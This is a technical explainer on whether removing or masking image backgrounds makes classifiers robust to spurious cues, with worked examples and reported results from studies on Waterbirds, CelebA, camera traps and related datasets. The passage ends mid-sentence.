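When the conditions hold, masking makes the classifier's prediction for each image invariant to the background. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines a strict version of this property, in which the predictor may use only the part of the input that the cue does not affect. A developer who cannot edit the scenes might instead check whether the classifier's predictions correlate with the background. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes (2023) proves that invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that these independences do not imply invariance or even limit how far a model is from it.

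For example, suppose half of the birds in each class face left, whatever the scene. A classifier predicts "waterbird" for left-facing birds on water and right-facing birds on land, and "landbird" otherwise. It predicts "waterbird" for half the birds on each background, so its predictions are uncorrelated with the scene, but moving any bird from land to water reverses the prediction.

Which independence to check also depends on how the labels arose. A bird's species determines how the bird looks, so the label causes the image. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* shows that an invariant predictor's answers are then independent of the cue among images with the same label, but not necessarily overall. A perfectly masked classifier will answer "waterbird" more often for pictures taken at sea because more of those pictures contain waterbirds. If the image instead causes the label,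 and only a common cause links the cue and the label, an invariant predictor's answers are independent of the cue overall.

### The information cost

What removal can lose is the *conditional mutual information* between the label and the background, given the foreground:

*I*(*Y*; *B* | *F*) = *H*(*Y* | *F*) − *H*(*Y* | *F*, *B*)

Here *H* is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty after seeing the object, and the second is the uncertainty after seeing both the object and the background. The difference is how much the background reduces this uncertainty once the object is visible.

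A background that predicts the label well on its own can add almost no information once the object is visible. Grass is strong evidence for a cow when nothing else is visible, but it adds very little when a large, sharp cow stands in the middle. Training and testing without backgrounds lowered accuracy by only about two points on ImageNet-9, where most objects are large and central. The drop should be larger for small, distant or blurred objects.

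To see when removing the background is worth the lost context, suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common kinds of object. Half of the objects are clear, and the foreground alone gives the right answer for 95% of them. The other half are blurred, and the foreground alone gives the right answer for only 60%. The background indicates the right class in 80% of the training pictures, and its errors are independent of the foreground's errors given the label.

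On a clear picture, the foreground indicates the correct class 95% of the time and the background 80% of the time, so the best rule follows the foreground. On a blurred picture, the foreground is right only 60% of the time, so the best rule follows the background. This combined rule scores (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5% in training, compared with (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5% for the foreground alone.

The background contributes about 0.27 bits of information on a blurred picture and 0.06 bits on a clear one, or 0.16 bits on average. On a clear picture, the background changes how confident the classifier should be, but never its answer. Removing the background can therefore lose information without reducing accuracy.

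Now let *q* be the background's reliability where the classifier is used. The combined rule still follows the background on blurred pictures, so it scores 47.5% + 50% × *q*. The last column of the table is for a cruder rule that follows the background on every picture.

| Reliability of the background, *q* | Foreground only | Combined rule | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 77.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
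| 60% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 20% |

Removing the background improves accuracy over the combined rule only when *q* is below 60%. This threshold equals the foreground's accuracy on blurred pictures, because the two rules differ only on those pictures. A background can therefore become much less reliable than it was in training and still be worth keeping. With fewer blurred pictures, removal would change accuracy less, but the threshold would still be 60%.

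The calculation assumes that training finds the best combination, but networks often give simple background cues more weight than they should. Removing the background does better than always following it once *q* falls below 77.5%. The case for removal is therefore stronger when a network overuses the background.

At *q* = 20% the background points to the wrong class four times out of five, so it is as informative as before. A rule that treated each background as evidence for the opposite class would score 87.5% again. The combined rule fails because it keeps the weight it learned for the background in training. Methods that adjust this weight can avoid the drop in accuracy without removing any of the input.

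The third condition also matters here. If the share of blurred pictures rises from 50% to 80%, the foreground-only classifier's accuracy drops from 77.5% to 67%, even though changes in the background don't affect it. On the same pictures, the combined rule is 83% accurate if the background is still 80% reliable.

### Losing accuracy without losing information

Removing an input cannot improve the best possible rule, but a trained network rarely learns that rule. With little data, removal can help even when the training and test distributions are the same. Keeping only the optic disc helped in the small set of eye photographs, perhaps because the models had fewer irrelevant pixels to fit. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removal can also lower accuracy even when the remaining input has as much information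 about the label as the full input.

Khani and Liang studied linear regression, where the target *y* is a number, here a weighted sum of *core features* *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, without noise. The spurious cue *s* is another weighted sum of the same features, so it adds no information for someone who knows all the features and their true weights. The model is *overparameterised*, meaning it has more features than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work found that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to reach that setting.

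Their smallest example has two core features:

*y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂
*s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂

The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, which gives *s* = 1 and *y* = 2, so it provides no information about how *z*₂ affects the target. A *core model*, which receives only *z*₁ and *z*₂, gives them weights of 2 and 0, whose squares sum to 4. A *full model*, which also receives *s*, can fit the example with a smaller sum of squares, 2, by giving *z*₁ and *s* weights of 1 each. Its prediction is *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *αz*₂.

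So the full model uses the cue to make a guess about a feature that never varied in training. For a test case with *z*₁ = *z*₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4 and the core model predicts 2. If *α* = 2, the guess is right and the full model predicts 4. If *α* = −2, the full model predicts 0, and removing the cue helps. In this example, removal increases the error whenever *α* lies between 0 and 4.

The same comparison works for any number of features:

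error of full model − error of core model = *w*²*V* − 2*wC*

Here *w* is the full model's weight on the cue. *V* is the average squared size of the part of the cue that comes from directions of variation absent from the training data. *C* is the average product of that part and the corresponding part of the target. The full model is better when *w* and *C* have the same sign and *w* is not too large. This happens when the cue and the target are related in the unseen directions roughly as they were in the seen ones.

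*V* and *C* depend on the test data, so removal can help one group and harm another. Khani and Liang add a third feature to the example, with *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The full model predicts 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, and the core model again predicts 2*z*₁. Removing *s* increases the error for groups that differ mainly in *z*₂ and reduces it for groups that differ mainly in *z*₃.

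### Why balanced data is not enough

A developer can balance the data so that the cue and the label are independent in both training and testing, but Khani and Liang prove that this does not determine whether removing the cue helps. One of their examples has four features, with the label *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₃ and the cue *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ − *z*₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0), with *y* = 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with *y* = 0. The cue equals 1 in both, so it cannot distinguish between the labels. The full model still gives it a weight of 1/3, because that reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 2/3.

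The table shows two test sets. Khani and Liang give the first, and the second follows from the same trained weights.

| Test set | Features | *s* | *y* | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| First | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second | (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second | (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

Removing the cue lowers the average squared error from 0.94 to 0.50 on the first set and raises it from 0.44 to 1 on the second. The cue and the labels have the same values in both sets and in training, so a table of how often each label occurs with each cue, like the group counts for Waterbirds, is not enough to determine whether removal will help.

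Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on others. In another example, *y* is the sum of three features, each with a weight of 2, and there are two cues, *s*₁ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₃. After training on one example in which only *z*₁ is nonzero, the model gives each cue a weight of 2/3. Without *s*₂, the weight of *s*₁ rises to 1, which changes the model's implied weight for *z*₂ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. By analogy, if the hospital's marker is removed from an X-ray, a network might rely more on some other trace of the hospital.

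These proofs apply only loosely to photographs, because a bird does not determine the scenery behind it. But they do show that removing part of the input can do harm even when no information is lost, if the training data leaves much undetermined.

### Experiments and a remedy based on unlabelled data

Khani and Liang then trained small nonlinear models on three datasets. In Double-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side. The label is the left digit, the cue is the right digit, and the two match 90% of the time. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to detect lipstick, and the cue is whether the person wears earrings. In the third dataset, a collection of online comments, the model has to detect toxicity, and the cues are identity terms such as "gay".

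For the two image datasets, "removal" is milder than masking. The full model receives the image and the cue as a separate input, while the core model receives only the image, so the right digit and the earrings stay visible. The last column of the table is for Khani and Liang's remedy.

| Dataset and group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
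| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
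| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by about one point or less, but it affected some groups much more. In CelebA, accuracy rose by 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick and fell by 11 points for people with both. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on who will appear in the pictures. If the four CelebA groups were equally common, the core model would score 77.6% and the full model 73.3%.

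Khani and Liang also measured *robust accuracy*, which counts an answer as right only if it stays right for every value of the cue. The full model fell to 66.7% on CelebA and 47.3% on Double-MNIST, while the core model kept its ordinary accuracy because it does not receive the cue. Removing hair color, a second cue, made the CelebA model slightly more sensitive to earrings, which agrees with the theory. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

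These models had only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. On Double-MNIST, the difference between the full and core models shrank as the training set grew, as expected if the cue mainly compensates for variation missing from the training data. The loss therefore matters most for small datasets, which are common in medicine.

The remedy, *robust self-training*, needs additional unlabeled examples. A developer first trains the full model and uses it to label the new examples, then trains a second model, without the cue, on both the original and new labels. In the two-feature example, the second model would learn the weights 2 and *α*, and so make the same predictions as the full model without receiving *s*. In the experiments, the second model recovered most of the lost average accuracy on CelebA and all of it on Double-MNIST. It kept nearly all of the gain for people with only earrings, but lost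 much of the gain for mismatched digits.

Self-training passes on the first model's errors along with its useful guesses. It also cannot replace information that the remaining input lacks. In the example with blurred objects, no classifier that sees only the foreground can exceed 77.5% accuracy, whatever labels it trains on.

### Judging whether a cue will stay reliable

The decision in the break-even example depends on *q*, and a developer with pictures from only one source cannot tell how *q* will change elsewhere. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) describes *reactive* methods as using unlabelled samples from the new setting to adjust the model. Without such samples, a developer has to consider why the cue accompanies the label.

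Castro and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that forcing the first to change would alter the probabilities of the second, with all else held constant. The images alone do not determine the arrows, so the first step is to find out how people collected and labelled them. To find the direction between image and label, one can ask whether editing the image before labelling would have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so in that case the disease causes the image. But a dermatologist who labels a lesion "suspicious" by looking at the image might have decided differently, so there the image causes the label. The background may also have influenced that label if the dermatologist saw the whole picture.

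A cue can accompany the label because the label causes it, as when a disease produces fluid. The two can also share a cause, such as the hospital, which affects both how ill the patients are and how the images look. Or the link may come from how people selected the images. If they included images that showed either a rare disease or an unusual appearance, the two become associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among patients. There is no reason to expect an association that comes only from selection to hold outside the dataset.

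Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, use such diagrams to test whether a prediction is stable across settings. The developer marks every arrow whose strength or form may differ between settings. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association. The prediction is stable if no open path between its inputs and the label contains a marked arrow, and if the process that produces the label is stable.

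A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia illustrates the danger. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital often sent them straight to intensive care. The association was real in the hospital's records, but the original study was meant to decide whom to admit, and a patient who has not yet been admitted has not received that care. The arrow from asthma to intensive care represents an admission policy, so the developer should mark it.

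Puffins nest on coasts and catch fish, so photographs of them often show the sea. Because the species determines the habitat and the habitat determines much of the background, another photographer in another year would find the same connection. The cue can still fail, for instance in a zoo. The right conclusion also depends on which birds live nearby, since an ocean scene cannot make a puffin likely where there are none. But this second problem is a prevalence shift, and Castro and colleagues note that a developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct for it. If the scene multiplies the odds of "puffin" by 4, it still does so at the new site, and only the starting odds change.

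Portable X-ray machines are a different case because the cue they create depends on hospital policy. Staff may use them for patients too ill to reach the radiology department, and their images look different, so traces of the machine predict severe disease. If a hospital starts using portable machines for every patient in isolation, the cue weakens at once, although neither the disease nor the patients have changed. The choice of scanning protocol can create a similar cue. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* gives the example of patients with suspected interstitial lung disease, who may receive scans designed to confirm it, while other patients receive a general protocol. Across 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, the same study found that standard evaluation overestimated accuracy by 20% on average compared with external tests, and attributed this to hidden shortcuts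 from how the data was acquired.

Before deleting a region, a developer can ask what would have to change for the cue it contains to fail. A cue that would fail only if a bird's diet changed will probably last, but one that depends on a purchasing decision or a memo to staff probably won't. Many cues fall in between, and Castro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct answer about the causal structure. They advise stating the assumptions so that others can dispute them.

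### Stable and unstable cues in the same pixels

Masking the background removes any useful information in it along with the rest. For example, blacking out the background of a camera-trap picture removes both the habitat, which may be useful at a new site, and the particular rocks in front of that camera, which are not.

Dropping an input may also fail to remove an unstable cue. In another example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the hospital department affects the style of a chest X-ray, including its text, orientation and colouring. Because the style affects the image the model reads, the image still contains information about the department after the separate style variables are dropped. In their diagram, the only stable prediction available by dropping inputs is the overall rate of pneumonia, which doesn't use the image.

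More selective methods try to cancel the unstable arrow and keep the rest. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, do this by estimating what the data would look like if the unstable process no longer determined its variable. They prove that this finds stable relationships in strictly more situations than methods that only choose which inputs to use. However, it requires a causal diagram, and some of the quantities such methods use cannot be estimated from the training data. These methods are also harder to apply to pixels than to a table of named variables, because nobody has listed which pixels express the department's style.

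Even a correct verdict that a cue is unstable does not mean that removing it will raise average accuracy. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria tested this on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and weather. They trained models on one season and tested them on the other three. One model used all four weather measurements, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had selected as stable across seasons. (The algorithm had access to some data from every season, which a developer facing a truly new setting would not have.)

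| Squared error of rental predictions | All measurements | Stable measurements only |
|---|---|---|
| Same season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was worse on average, even in unfamiliar seasons, but its errors varied much less. The model with all measurements did very badly in the worst cases. Temperature was evidently useful in most seasons but seriously misleading in some.

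The same can happen with backgrounds. Suppose ten hospitals with equal numbers of patients use the classifier from the break-even example. The background remains 80% reliable at eight of them but falls to 20% at the other two. The combined rule then averages 81.5% accuracy, four percentage points better than the foreground alone, but its accuracy is 57.5% at the two hospitals where the background is unreliable. A developer who wants the fewest errors overall should keep the background, but one who must guarantee a minimum standard at every hospital should remove it unless they can detect where it has become unreliable.

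## Masking and cropping photographs before classification

A developer who decides to remove the background from photographs needs a procedure that works on pictures nobody has outlined. It usually has five steps:

1. A detector finds the object and returns a rectangle around it, with a confidence score.
2. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the object.
3. The program overwrites all other pixels with black, grey or random noise.
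4. It cuts out a square around the object and resizes it to the classifier's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels.
5. The classifier labels the result.

Cropping alone skips steps 2 and 3, and masking alone skips step 4. The crop is square because squeezing a long rectangle into a square input would distort the animal.

The program also needs a rule for pictures in which the detector finds nothing. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) describes cropping camera-trap pictures around the most confident detection if its score exceeds 0.6 and otherwise keeping the whole picture. Vyskočil and Picek (2024) compared two rules in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*. Treating every picture without a detection as empty gave an accuracy of 49% to 50%, while passing those pictures to a second classifier trained on whole images gave 67% to 68%.

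### Where the mask comes from

Hand-drawn outlines are usually the most accurate masks, but a person would have to draw one for every new picture. They are more practical as training data for a segmentation model. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained such a model on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with an outline for each bird. CUB also supplied the birds in Waterbirds. They measured the quality of the masks with the Dice score:

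Dice = 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in predicted mask + pixels in true mask)

A perfect mask scores 100%. The model scored 96.1% for the bird pixels on ordinary CUB test pictures and 91.8% on Waterbirds, so its masks also got somewhat worse when the scenery changed.

A general segmentation model can outline many kinds of object without training for the task. Segment Anything, for example, can outline the object inside a rectangle, but a detector must first find the object and supply the rectangle. Other systems take a text prompt such as "bird", so the developer must know what kind of object each picture contains. Vyskočil and Picek found that Segment Anything worked fairly well on a wide range of species but began to fail on infrared pictures and small animals.

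### Early and late masking

A classifier has two parts. The *backbone*, *h*, turns the picture *x* into a *feature map*, a coarse grid with a list of numbers at each position. The *head*, *g*, combines these lists into a score for each class. The mask *m* can go before or after the backbone:

early masking: scores = *g*(*h*(*x* ⊙ *m*))
late masking: scores = *g*(*h*(*x*) ⊙ *m*′)

Here *m*′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature map. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so each position in *m*′ covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Late masking lets the backbone process an ordinary picture, without a large black area, but it removes the background only after the backbone has mixed information from the background and the object.

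For example, take a row of five pixels with a bird in the middle one and water in the other four. Suppose that each layer of the network replaces every value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. After two layers, the middle position holds

(1 × first + 2 × second + 3 × third + 2 × fourth + 1 × fifth) / 9.

Only a third of the value at the middle position comes from the bird, and the other two thirds come from water. A late mask deletes the other positions but keeps this mixed value. An early mask would have set the four water pixels to zero before the first average. Real networks learn their weights and have many more layers, so one position can depend on most of the picture. In a vision transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other patch in each layer.

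### Testing both masks on changed backgrounds

Aniraj and colleagues trained networks to identify 200 bird species using 5,994 CUB pictures, then tested them on 5,794 other CUB pictures and on Waterbirds. The task on Waterbirds was still to identify the species, so the results are not comparable with accuracies for the two-class task. The team trained only the final layer of some networks, keeping the pretrained backbone frozen, and fine-tuned every layer of others.

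| Network and masking | CUB, frozen | CUB, fine-tuned | Waterbirds, frozen | Waterbirds, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, none | 88.0% | 89.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, late | 87.7% | 88.8% | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, early | 85.7% | 90.3% | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, none | 89.2% | 89.4% | 76.6% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B, late | 88.6% | 90.7% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B, early | 90.1% | 91.4% | 86.9% | 88.8% |

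Early masking gave the best accuracy on changed backgrounds in all four cases. With it, the fine-tuned ViT-B, a vision transformer, gained 20 points on Waterbirds and 2 points on ordinary pictures. Without a mask, fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.6% to 68.4%, probably because the model learned which habitats go with which species. CUB has only about 30 training pictures per species, so the mask may also have helped by leaving fewer irrelevant pixels to fit.

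With a frozen backbone, early masking lowered accuracy on ordinary CUB pictures by 0.7 to 2.3 points for all three sizes of ConvNeXt and by 0.3 points for the smallest transformer. Most of the loss probably came from the backbone never having adapted to black surroundings, rather than from missing context. Fine-tuning turned ConvNeXt-B's 2.3-point loss into a 0.7-point gain, although the masked pictures held no more information than before.

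Aniraj and colleagues also tried masking only the training pictures or only the test pictures, with frozen backbones:

| Pictures with early masking | ConvNeXt-B, CUB | ConvNeXt-B, Waterbirds | ViT-B, CUB | ViT-B, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Training only | 84.4% | 67.2% | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| Test only | 77.5% | 68.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Training and test | 85.7% | 80.1% | 90.1% | 86.9% |

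Masking images only in training or only at testing raised ConvNeXt-B's score on Waterbirds by at most 2.5 points, while masking them at both stages raised it by 14. On ordinary pictures, masking only at testing lowered its score by more than 10 points. A mismatch between training and testing hurt the transformer, ViT-B, much less. Adding masks to a finished classifier, or training with masks and then leaving them out in use, is therefore unlikely to work well, particularly for a convolutional network.

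Another experiment supports the explanation that late masks fail because features mix. Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned the small ConvNeXt with the mask at three depths. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.2% with the mask applied after the last stage, 81.2% after the second-to-last stage, and 88.0% when it was applied to the image. For the largest ConvNeXt, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points when the mask was moved one stage earlier, but by almost 9 when it was moved to the image.

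The weakness of late masking in the fine-tuned transformer depends partly on what the classification head receives as input. A vision transformer keeps one list of numbers for each patch and an extra list, the *class token*, that summarises the picture. The results above are for heads that received both. Across the three possible inputs to the head, late masking ranged from 74.8% to 84.5% on Waterbirds, with the highest result from the average of the patches alone, while early masking stayed between 88.6% and 89.2%. A good choice of input can therefore recover much of the loss from late masking, but early masking depends far less on that choice.

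The early masks came from a segmenter trained on outlines of the same 200 species, which makes this a favourable test. A developer working with a new kind of object may have no outlines to train a segmenter on.

### Learning a mask from class labels

Several methods train the mask together with the classifier, using only the label of each picture. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, add small networks that look at the feature maps from several stages of a backbone and produce a mask of zeros and ones for each. The masked maps then go to the classifier. If a mask deletes something useful, the classification loss rises, and training adjusts the mask. For the bird datasets with misleading scenes, Alshami and colleagues added a penalty:

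penalty = (*r* − *τ*)²

Here *r* is the share of positions that the mask keeps, and *τ* is a target. The target starts at 100% and gradually falls to 25% or 35%, so the network has to discard most of the grid.

They tested this on Waterbirds, on a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its usual type of background, and on TravelingBirds. In TravelingBirds, each of the 200 species appears in its own type of scene during training, and the test pictures break this link. The table shows results for a small ConvNeXt, with the range over four settings of the method in the last column.

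| Test | No mask | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% |
| Waterbirds without exceptions, worst group | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% |
| TravelingBirds, accuracy | 59.5% | 71.0–77.4% |

The second row is surprising because a mask that keeps only water would allow perfect training accuracy when every waterbird in training is on water. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to choose a few regions will choose those that generalise best. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helps, since it gives the backbone features for recognising birds. Another backbone, ResNet-50, gained much less. On the version without exceptions, two settings scored 52.2% and 40.1%, compared with 41.3% for the plain network.

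Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the method has found the bird. Alshami and colleagues used a tool that highlights influential regions to measure how much of the evidence for a prediction lay within the bird's true outline. In one setting, worst-group accuracy on the version without exceptions rose from 39.6% to 77.1%, while this share stayed at 57.2%. The masks are also late masks, applied to feature maps, so a position inside the bird can still carry information about the water around it.

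Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, avoid this leak with two transformers. The first receives the whole picture and divides it into one or more object parts and a background, using class labels and some assumptions about what parts look like. The second receives only the patches in the object parts. In each layer of a transformer, a patch collects information from the others using weights that come from a set of scores:

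weights = softmax(scores + *M*)

Softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. *M* is 0 when both patches are foreground and −∞ when either is background, and the −∞ makes the weight exactly zero. The background therefore cannot enter at any layer, and there are no black pixels for the network to respond to. Each patch has to be either fully included or fully excluded, because a *soft* mask with values such as 0.1 would let some background through.

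On ImageNet-9, this model scored 93.5% with backgrounds from the same class and 91.1% with random ones, a background gap of 2.4 points. A plain transformer of the same size and with similar initial training had a gap of 6.0 points. Accuracy on the original pictures was 97.5% for this model and 98.1% for the plain transformer.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, also learn a mask for the input, mainly to show users which parts of a picture were enough for a prediction. They fill the deleted area with noise *N* that has the same average brightness and spread as the picture:

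masked picture = *M* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *N*

Here *M* is the mask, with values from 0 to 1. Filling the removed area with noise instead of black is meant to keep the masked picture closer to ordinary pictures. The training loss rewards correct answers with and without the mask, similar internal representations of the two versions, and masks that are smooth and mostly close to 0 or 1.

| Task | Plain network | With learned mask |
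|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT scans | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.2% |

When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto ten kinds of scenery, the plain network's accuracy was 57.2%, and the network with the mask reached 60.0%. Both scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs that often show objects in misleading surroundings. These gains are small for a method that hides much of each picture, but the training loss does not require the mask to follow the object's outline. The mask only has to keep enough of the picture for a correct answer, which in ordinary ImageNet photographs can include the background. The ultrasound masks were less focused because the scans' black borders already met much of the requirement to delete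 pixels.

### Cropping animals in camera-trap pictures

Most of these robustness tests paste objects onto new scenes. A pasted bird has no shadow, its lighting may not match the scene, and no grass covers its feet. Its abrupt edges might make it easier to segment than a real bird, or the odd lighting might make it harder. Camera traps offer a more realistic test because they photograph the same species against different real backgrounds.

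Researchers have cropped camera-trap photographs for years. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) reported significantly better results with crops than with whole images and suggested that this was because crops contain fewer background pixels. But when Beery and colleagues reviewed earlier camera-trap studies in 2018, they found none that had tested a classifier at new locations.

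Vyskočil and Picek made that comparison on the pictures collected by Beery and colleagues. They trained three kinds of network on whole pictures, on crops from a general animal detector, and on crops with the remaining background removed by Segment Anything. The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 |
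| Crop | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 |
| Crop and mask | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 |

Cropping raised accuracy by 4 points at familiar locations and by 20 at new ones. Part of the gain comes from preserving more detail. An animal that spans a tenth of the frame is only about 22 pixels wide after the program shrinks the whole picture to 224 pixels, but it can fill nearly all 224 in a crop. More detail should help at familiar locations too, so the much larger gain at new ones suggests that removing the scenery also matters.

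*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) enlarged full frames from 224 to 896 pixels a side, which modestly improved two of three networks. Crops still did better than full frames at either size. This doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a distant chimpanzee may still occupy more pixels in a crop than in the enlarged frame.

Vyskočil and Picek compared crops with masked crops for three networks on three datasets, and masking lowered overall accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. At new locations, one network gained half a point from the mask and the other two lost 3 to 4 points. The background left in the corners of a crop therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining 13-point difference between locations. Lighting, camera angle and the mix of species can also differ between locations. A faulty mask can also remove part of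 the animal that a generous crop would have kept.

These results may somewhat overstate the benefit of cropping. Vyskočil and Picek saw a smaller gain on European pictures, about 5 points instead of 10, and suggest that the detector's developers had probably not trained it on those pictures. Still, cropping is now common practice. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) crops every detected animal before grouping pictures by species, and cites earlier work that established this as best practice.

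### Choosing the right object

A general segmentation model returns every object in a picture, so the object that the label describes still has to be chosen. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) separate this choice from the quality of the outlines. They use a segmentation model that divides a picture into unnamed regions. For each region, they paint everything else grey, crop the picture to a square and resize it. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, then classifies the chosen region without further training.

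Rubinstein and colleagues chose the region in two ways. The practical way takes the region on which five versions of CLIP are most certain on average. The other takes the region that gives the correct label the highest probability. This is impossible in real use, where the correct label is unknown, but they included it to show what a nearly perfect choice would make possible.

| Test | Whole picture | Chosen by certainty | Chosen with the correct label |
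|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |

The method uses the correct label, which might inflate the last column, because it could pick a patch of water whenever the label is "waterbird". In a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, however, it picked something other than the bird only five times. Using the birds' true outlines gave 96.7%, slightly more than the 96.0% in the table, so the Waterbirds figure is a fair estimate of what good masks can do.

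The practical method gained only 3 points on Waterbirds and lost 3 on ImageNet-9. A simpler rule, which takes the region where a single CLIP model gives its highest probability to any class, scored 78.6% on Waterbirds, worse than using no mask. Choosing regions well on ordinary photographs also does not ensure good results on Waterbirds. Average certainty and the correct label separated objects from background almost equally well on ImageNet photographs, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.901, but their Waterbirds results differed by 9 points.

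Rubinstein and colleagues also tested their method on CounterAnimals, a collection of real photographs of animals against common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points more accurate on the photographs with common backgrounds. After they painted the background grey, using the correct label to choose the region to keep, the gap was still 8.5 points. The background can't easily explain this remaining gap, so the photographs with less common backgrounds are probably harder in other ways, perhaps because the animals are less clearly visible. A drop in accuracy on real photographs with unusual backgrounds can therefore overstate how much a classifier relies on the background and how much accuracy masking could recover.

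Few of these tests have several plausible foreground objects in one picture. UrbanCars places a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car, but the labels describe only the cars. Vyskočil and Picek left out the rare pictures with more than one species. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* crops each detected animal separately, which works for naming every animal but not when a picture has a single label that applies to only one of its objects. In the ImageNet photograph of an angler with a tench, a segmentation model could outline both the man and the fish perfectly, and the program would still have to choose which to keep. The prompt "fish" would select the right object if every label named a kind of fish, but if some labels named people, choosing the prompt would require knowing part of the answer that the classifier is supposed to give.

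## Training a classifier to ignore the background

A developer can also keep the backgrounds and train the classifier to ignore them. If the training pictures show every kind of object in front of every kind of scene, the scene no longer predicts the label, so the network gains nothing by using it. After training, the classifier takes ordinary photographs without a segmentation model, so a bad outline can't cut off part of the object. But the network may learn to ignore only the kinds of scene it has seen, whereas a correct, fixed mask guarantees that the background can't affect the prediction.

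The most direct method is *background swapping*, which pastes the foreground of one picture onto the background of another, chosen without regard to the label. If P is the distribution of foregrounds *F*, backgrounds *B* and labels *Y* in the original pictures, the swapped pictures follow

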